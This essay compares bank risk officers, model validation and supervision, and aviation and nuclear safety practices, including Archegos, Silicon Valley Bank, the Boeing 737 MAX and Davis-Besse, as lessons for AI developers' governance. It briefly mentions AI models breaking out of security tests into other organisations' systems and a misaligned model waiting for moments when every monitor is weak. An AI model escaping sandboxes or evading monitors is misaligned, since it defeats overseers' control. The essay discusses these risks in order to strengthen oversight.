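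The study's main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average fall on a bad day was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function would have cut it to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This is evidence about outcomes, though the effect is modest and concerns shareholders' losses.

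A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would be a sign of caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out partly by measuring the index before the losses and by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture.

To test whether caution explained the link between stronger risk functions and lower risk, Ellul and Yerramilli used the behaviour of other banks. Many companies had strengthened their risk functions after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. For each company, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much others of similar size had done so by 2000, and used this to predict the company's own index in later years. A company's own caution should not affect what its peers did. Companies with a higher predicted index still had lower risk,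 so caution alone probably doesn't explain the link. But banks of similar size may have had other things in common, and the prediction was statistically rather weak for tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole effect.

Two of their lesser results are also relevant to AI developers. When they split the index into its parts, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, not the officer's relative pay. The companies that suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions afterwards any more than the others did, so a bad experience does not guarantee that a company will improve.

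### Whom the officer reports to

A chief executive who wants growth can overrule a risk officer who reports to them. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, therefore expected banks to do better if the officer reported to the board. Across 372 American banks, neither a risk officer on the executive board nor a risk committee made a significant difference to share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. Reporting lines seemed to matter a great deal, but they could study these at only 85 mostly larger banks. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

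These results depend on thirteen banks. The officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six, while the other 72 banks fell into neither category. A gap of 52 points is implausibly large for the effect of a reporting line, when the average bank in the group lost 26%. The thirteen banks probably differed in other ways too, and Aebi and colleagues concede that they had no valid statistical way to deal with this. Reporting to the board is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

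Their less well-known result is that, among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee did worse, but the disadvantage shrank the more often the committee met. They estimate that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as those without one. The average committee met about four times.

### Studies that found no benefit

Both studies compare banks that mostly chose their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed some of that choice by requiring American banks above certain sizes to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses the law as a natural experiment, comparing how risk changed at banks that had to comply and at banks that did not. It also compares banks on either side of a size threshold. It finds that neither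 the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

This is better evidence about causes than Ellul and Yerramilli's, but it is narrower, because it tests whether having a risk officer matters and provides little evidence about the officer's rank or the directors' experience. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person no real power. The two results are consistent if the officer's standing within the bank matters and merely having an officer doesn't, although nobody has tested the effect of standing with an equally good experiment.

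Appointing a risk officer might make a bank take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studies why large American banks bought more new and complex derivatives after appointing risk officers. It suggests that the officers aimed to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive, and that other managers policed themselves less once somebody else had the job, an effect it calls "organizational licensing". The study measures derivatives, not losses, and a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the appointments may not have caused the increase. Still, licensing is a plausible danger for AI developers, whose engineers could easily come to regard safety as another team's job.

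### Archegos at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's chief risk officer sat on its executive board, so the bank would have scored well on part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune.

Archegos used swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank's protection was margin, the collateral the client hands over at the start. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%. On a $1 billion position that is $75 million, so if the shares fell 30% and the client could not pay, the bank would lose $225 million.

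The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report in July 2021. It found that during 2020 Archegos's potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, rose to more than ten times its $20 million limit. Archegos also broke limits on its losses in a simulated market crash. Both the risk team inside the trading business and the separate credit risk department knew about these breaches, and some employees raised concerns.

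In September 2020 the warnings reached the Counterparty Oversight Committee, a group of senior business and risk managers. The committee wanted better margin terms, but the terms stayed the same, and it did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. By then Archegos's positions at the bank had grown to about $20 billion. In February staff had sent Archegos a proposal for margin that would rise with the risk of its positions, but Archegos cancelled three follow-up calls at short notice. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse nevertheless paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its positions, and let it add $1.5 billion of positions at higher margins. Archegos defaulted a week later.

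Credit Suisse's contract with Archegos allowed it to raise the margin at three days' notice, but the business did not want to upset a client who could go elsewhere. Neither of the division's two heads believed he was specifically responsible for supervising Archegos. The head of the risk team inside the business had previously handled the Archegos relationship as a salesman. The credit risk department kept discussing Archegos's limit breaches with the business instead of taking them to the bank's top executives. Above all, breaching a limit led to discussion but no automatic restriction, so the breaches could continue while staff discussed them.

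Archegos had lied to its banks about its portfolio, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024, but the limits it broke at Credit Suisse relied on the bank's own figures. Among Archegos's other banks, Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, while Goldman Sachs lost very little, partly because it sold its Archegos-linked shares faster in the last days. Credit Suisse earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020 and lost more than 275 times that amount.

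### The empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. After it collapsed in March 2023, Banking Dive and others treated the case as a lesson in why the post matters. The bank had bought long-term bonds with money that customers could withdraw at any time, and the bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

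Judging by the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, Silicon Valley Bank had a risk officer while it built up most of the danger, so the vacancy probably explains only part of its failure. The officer left the role in April 2022, and a successor arrived around the end of the year. But the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and it had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when it bought many of the bonds.

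The vacancy may have mattered more to what happened next. During 2022 the bank gave up hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. A respected risk officer might have objected, or pressed for new capital while investors were still willing to provide it. However, the review puts far more weight on the directors and executives than on the vacancy. The board did not hold managers to account, and executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns but not on any measure of risk. Supervisors also criticised the board, the risk management programme and internal audit in May 2022, so filling the vacancy would have left many other problems unsolved.

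### Rules for checking models

In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank dealt with a breached risk limit by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. The model then showed less risk, although the bank's bonds and deposits were the same. Rules on model risk are meant to prevent such changes. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

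American regulators set out the main practices for managing the risks of banks' models in 2011. A bank should keep an inventory of its models and have each one validated by people who did not build it. They examine the model's logic and data and compare its predictions with what later happened. The bank also needs "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed. This process is the closest financial equivalent to a review of an AI model.

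| Practice | For a credit-scoring model | For a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every model in use, with its purpose and owner | The list would have to include research models that the developer never plans to release |
| Independent validation | Staff who did not build the model check its logic, data and code | Evaluators repeat the tests for dangerous abilities, but can explain much less about why the model behaves as it does |
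| Comparison with outcomes | Predicted defaults against actual ones | Possible for common misbehaviour, but not for catastrophes |
| Effective challenge | Validators can get the model restricted or changed | Reviewers can usually only make recommendations |

Pressure can also weaken model validation. In early 2012, while a JPMorgan Chase trading unit was exceeding a risk limit, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk. The unit later lost about $6 billion. The bank's investigation found that the model depended on manually updated spreadsheets and contained a calculation error. It also found that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws because the unit was pressing them to hurry.

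On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 version. The Fed expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still emphasises validation, independent challenge and oversight of models from outside suppliers. It also lets banks adapt their checks to a model's complexity and importance.

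The guidance has little force, however. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators: "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though it covers other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to an AI system that a bank uses to score loan applications, but not to a chatbot built on one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. AI developers can borrow the method, but they can't cite it as a standard that regulators already apply to models like theirs.

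### Supervisors inside banks

In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as the precedent for embedded evaluators such as METR's team. Anthropic hopes that embedding evaluators will narrow the gap between their understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

There is fairly good evidence that supervision makes banks safer. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a regional supervisor of American savings institutions that relocated from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it. With fewer examinations, the institutions in its district took more risk than those elsewhere and were more likely to fail. Because the move was unrelated to how risky the institutions were, the study is closer to an experiment than most studies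 of banks.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' time than similar banks in districts with bigger banks. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

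Neither study isolates the effect of stationing examiners inside the bank. Dozens of examiners were working at JPMorgan when its trading unit ran up its losses in 2012, and they did not stop the losses. Long contact can also make supervisors reluctant to confront a bank. A 2009 report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from finance professor David Beim found that the New York Fed's supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

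Bank supervisors also have legal powers to demand records, order a bank to correct a problem, restrict its business, fine it and remove its executives, all without the bank's agreement. Banks may behave better under supervision mainly because they know supervisors can use these powers. METR has none of them at Anthropic, so the studies of supervision cannot show that METR's access will have a similar effect.

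Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not use their powers in time. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had begun work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it. They also have to keep most of their findings confidential, so depositors could not know how many problems remained open. METR can at least publish its main conclusions, which bank supervisors usually cannot.

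### What AI developers can take from banks

The clearest lesson from Credit Suisse is that breaching a limit should have a consequence that takes effect without another meeting. A bank could stop a client from adding positions after five days above a limit, unless a named executive grants a written exception with an end date. An AI developer could apply the same rule to the unmonitored jobs in the earlier example. If more than 1% of jobs ran outside the monitor for a day, no new unmonitored jobs could start until an executive outside the research team signed an exception. This rule would not require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Silicon Valley Bank in effect redefined its limit when it changed its model, and the developer would still have to prevent its staff from doing the same.

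The statistical evidence is harder to apply to AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 companies over many years, with a share price for every trading day. There are far fewer frontier developers, and their models change too fast for a long series of comparable years. Large American banks also have a legal duty to maintain a risk function. Most AI developers have chosen their own arrangements, so a study of them would face the same problem of separating the effect of a good risk function from the effect of a company's general caution.

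Banks can also put a price on much of their risk. They charge riskier borrowers more and hold capital against possible losses, so a risk officer and the people who want to make a deal can both argue in terms of money. At Credit Suisse, anyone could have compared the revenue from Archegos with the billions that the bank stood to lose. An AI risk officer has no accepted price for a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Much of the damage would also fall on people outside the company, so an AI developer has less reason to listen to its risk officer than Credit Suisse had, which failed to act even though most of the money at risk was its own.

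## Boeing, Davis-Besse and the record of safety management in aviation and nuclear power

In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained why he had resigned from OpenAI's safety team, writing that "the time for trial and error is over". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

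Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with redundant safeguards and careful planning to keep "occasional and inevitable human error" from leading to disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

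OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin notes that in the same week it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests, which is good evidence that the tests can stop a product. But Robinson's complaint was about how people work between launches, and OpenAI's worst failure so far happened during an internal test that its launch procedure did not cover.

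Aviation and nuclear power have very good safety records. It is less clear how much the practices Robinson wants to copy contributed to those records, and both industries have had failures that those practices should have prevented.

### Reporting a mistake without losing a licence

A safety management system is a company's standing procedure for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show that crews approach one airport too fast on 4% of landings, compared with 1% elsewhere. Safety staff find that air traffic controllers there give a key instruction late. The airline changes its procedure, asks the controllers to give the instruction earlier, and checks whether the rate falls. If it doesn't, the airline keeps treating the hazard as unresolved. A named executive is accountable for the whole process.

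Flight recorders show what an aircraft did but not what the crew misunderstood, so airlines also need pilots to report their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

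The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a national reporting system. Pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA has run the system since 1976. Many airlines also have their own programmes.

| | NASA's national system | An airline's own programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA, which removes the names before passing anything on | A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union |
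| Protection | The FAA can't use the report as evidence against the reporter, and normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach reported within 10 days | The airline and the FAA agree not to punish mistakes that the committee accepts |
| What it doesn't protect | Accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches | Crimes and deliberate or reckless breaches |
| How a report leads to change | NASA alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard and publishes the rest without names | The committee investigates and agrees on a correction |

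NASA has received more than two million reports. It can't order anyone to change anything, which is probably part of why people trust it. The airline committees are closer to a full escalation route, because the people who can change a procedure take part in them.

### Why American flying became safer

In the late 1990s the FAA and the airlines formed a joint team to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% within ten years. The team reports that the risk fell by 83%. Its members studied past accidents, agreed on the most promising remedies and adopted them voluntarily. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

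AI developers have no comparable outcome evidence, but formal safety management systems can explain little of the first fall. The FAA did not require airlines to have them until 2018, about ten years after the team reached its target. Confidential reporting and shared data are a more plausible explanation because they were already in use. But airlines were also installing instruments that warn pilots of high ground and buying more reliable aircraft, and there is no comparison group of American airlines that adopted the reporting and data sharing without the new equipment, or the reverse.

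The crash that ended that long run in January 2025 also shows that reporting a hazard does not ensure that anyone acts on it. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years, 85 of them very close. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

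Research on whether safety management systems work is thinner than the industry's confidence in them suggests. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met its criteria. Only 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the other 23 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries. Three were about aviation. Almost half of the 37 relied entirely on people's own reports of how safe their workplace was. The only randomised trial did not measure whether safety improved.

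The results for workplace injuries were mostly favourable. For example, two studies found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. For catastrophes, Thomas found only four studies with objective data. In one, scores from a standard audit of major hazard sites in Europe predicted neither injuries nor leaks. Another, from the United States, found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. If that is generally true, a company can reduce its minor incidents for years and learn little about its chance of a disaster.

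The bureau's summary states that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. Thomas is more cautious in the discussion, concluding that even the latest research could not adequately answer whether they do. Thomas also warns that companies keep adding components because nobody dares remove one, so the few that matter may get less attention. *AeroSafety World*, an aviation safety magazine, asked whether the concept had been "oversold" (Darby, 2013, *SMS Under the Microscope*). The argument for these systems is that some parts hardly need a trial, since an airline that never investigates its accidents will presumably repeat them.

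The ATSB has since begun another study because several recent investigations found significant problems in how operators apply safety management systems. Its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* will document the common deficiencies.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates much of the work of approving new aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing pays the engineers who do this work there, but they are supposed to decide as the FAA would. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, while it was developing the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

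The survey became public after two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the House of Representatives found that people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 one of the engineers with delegated authority asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing kept the design even though it was.

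The survey shows that Boeing knew, two years before the first crash, that more than a quarter of respondents were afraid to use the escalation route. It does not prove that pressure on any particular engineer led to the approval of MCAS.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came about three months later.

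Boeing later introduced a safety management system and a reporting channel called Speak Up. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress described a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of documents and held more than 250 interviews. Employees doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous, and many did not understand how the new system affected their work. Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who act for the FAA, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furlough ranking.

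A few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Boeing later said that reports to Speak Up rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Staff may have begun to trust the channel, or they may have had more to report.

Boeing would have earned credit for its safety management system and its reporting channel in a scoring exercise like SaferAI's. Employees who test an AI developer's models for dangerous abilities are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that most of these testers do not act for any regulator.

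### The hole at Davis-Besse

Nuclear operators face stricter rules, and British regulators have required nuclear safety cases for decades. The American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to shut down, and it came close to doing so at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

The core of the Davis-Besse reactor sits in a steel vessel under very high pressure. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the vessel's lid found a cavity about the size of a football next to the nozzle. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lining would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had burst, coolant would have escaped through the hole, and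 the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

| Period | What the operator knew | What the NRC knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Acid deposits were building up on the lid, and the openings were too small for a proper inspection | Boric acid could corrode steel; it had warned all plants in 1988 | The operator repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings |
| 1999–2001 | Rust particles were clogging air filters, in the end every other day | Inspectors knew about the filters | Staff changed the filters more often |
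| April 2000 | Rust-coloured acid had flowed out of the openings, and staff had photographed it | An inspector at the plant knew of deposits but did not follow them up | Staff removed only some of the acid, and the reactor restarted |
| Autumn 2001 | Earlier inspections had not covered the whole lid | Similar plants had cracked nozzles; the operator gave assurances about its own | The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then agreed to wait |

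The NRC had asked plants at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the two agreed on 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's leaders disputed this. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid $28 million to settle the criminal case.

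The postponement added only about six weeks to years of corrosion, so it was not the main cause. It matters because the NRC had a deadline, legal power and a drafted order, and still deferred to the operator's schedule. The NRC also relied heavily on what FirstEnergy told it, and inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the plant a good performer. The operator's staff had the filters, the photographs and the deposits, but apparently nobody connected them, much as happened with the three sightings at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

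Davis-Besse did have layers of protection, as Robinson recommends, and several of them failed for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If they are fully independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

So both safeguards fail together about once in 900 demands, and the second adds less than a tenth of the protection it seemed to add. At Davis-Besse, the shared cause was that both sides believed the deposits on the reactor lid were harmless.

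### Inspection by other operators

American nuclear operators also inspect each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants spends about two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO scores the plant and reports to the operator's chief executive, but not to the public. The industry's insurer considers the score when it sets premiums, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

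INPO has changed decisions by appealing to a company's board. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In early 1988 its president wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was the underlying problem, and the chief executive soon left. But INPO could go past management to the board because the NRC had already closed the plant. INPO teams also visited Davis-Besse during the years of corrosion and did not find it either.

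The American nuclear industry has improved a great deal. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a strong regulator, the operators' own safety culture and a method for focusing on the largest risks. All four affected every plant at the same time, so we can't tell from the shutdown figures how much each contributed.

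*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) examined whether nuclear plants with a better safety culture perform better. It used a survey of 2,876 people at 63 sites, which covered 97% of American nuclear plants. It compared each site's average survey score with eleven indicators, including unplanned shutdowns, human errors, injury rates and safety complaints to the NRC, measured at the time of the survey and a year later.

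Sites with higher scores did significantly better on several of the indicators. Morrow and colleagues had expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so culture scores would account for 4–9% of the differences between plants. Earlier research in other industries had found 5–15% for accidents and injuries. Both ranges indicate a real link but leave most of the differences unexplained.

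The survey covered many people, but the comparison is between only 63 sites. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.20 only about a third of the time. Eleven indicators at two dates also make 22 tests, of which about one would look significant by chance. Some indicators overlap with what the survey measured, since NRC inspectors record problems that they think reflect a plant's culture. Staff may also rate a plant's culture lower because the plant has had a bad year, though the later measurements partly address this.

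Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, so they had an interest in the result, but they also had data that outsiders would have struggled to get. The study's larger limitation is that none of the plants had a serious accident, so it links culture only to minor events. The American study that Thomas cites gives reason to doubt that minor events predict catastrophes.

The NRC does not legally require plant owners to have a good safety culture. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) complains that the agency praised such a culture in its 2011 policy statement without requiring it. Inspectors would find it hard to enforce beliefs, but they could enforce some of the conditions that support them, such as a ban on retaliation.

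### What AI companies could copy

Protected reporting is the easiest practice to copy, and it does not depend on understanding how models fail. An outside body with no power to punish anyone could replace the companies' own channels, collecting the reports, removing the names and publishing the lessons. It would need a different kind of protection from NASA's, because AI researchers have no licence to lose and mainly fear their employer. The airline programmes are a better model, since the airline signs an agreement not to punish honest mistakes. Such an agreement could also set out in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. According to Korbak and two colleagues, this was unclear when OpenAI dismissed them.

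Shared incident data would help AI developers for the same reason it helped aviation after 1974. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of security tests and into other organisations' systems within a single year. A developer could describe how a test environment failed without revealing how it trained the model. Airlines have an advantage because many fly the same aircraft, so a fault in one is likely to exist in the others. AI models differ more, but the tools around them, such as sandboxes and monitors, are probably similar enough for warnings to be useful.

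Peer inspection is harder to transfer to AI developers. Nuclear operators opened their plants to each other because another accident anywhere could have closed all of them, and because most were local monopolies with few commercial secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn what Anthropic has redacted from METR's reports. Inspectors from METR or a government institute avoid that problem, but they would still need the support that INPO has from an insurer and from a regulator able to close a plant.

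Of the safety practices used in aviation and nuclear power, redundant layers of protection, as currently practised, are the least suited to AI companies. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, and its failures are not deliberate. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spots, and a misaligned model might look for moments when every safeguard is weak. Extra layers are still worth having, especially ones that work differently, such as physically disconnecting a test from the internet.

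The slow planning that Robinson wants also depends on somebody having the power to insist on it. FirstEnergy had to negotiate for its extra weeks because a nuclear operator that skips a required inspection can lose its licence. An AI developer usually needs nobody else's approval to move faster.
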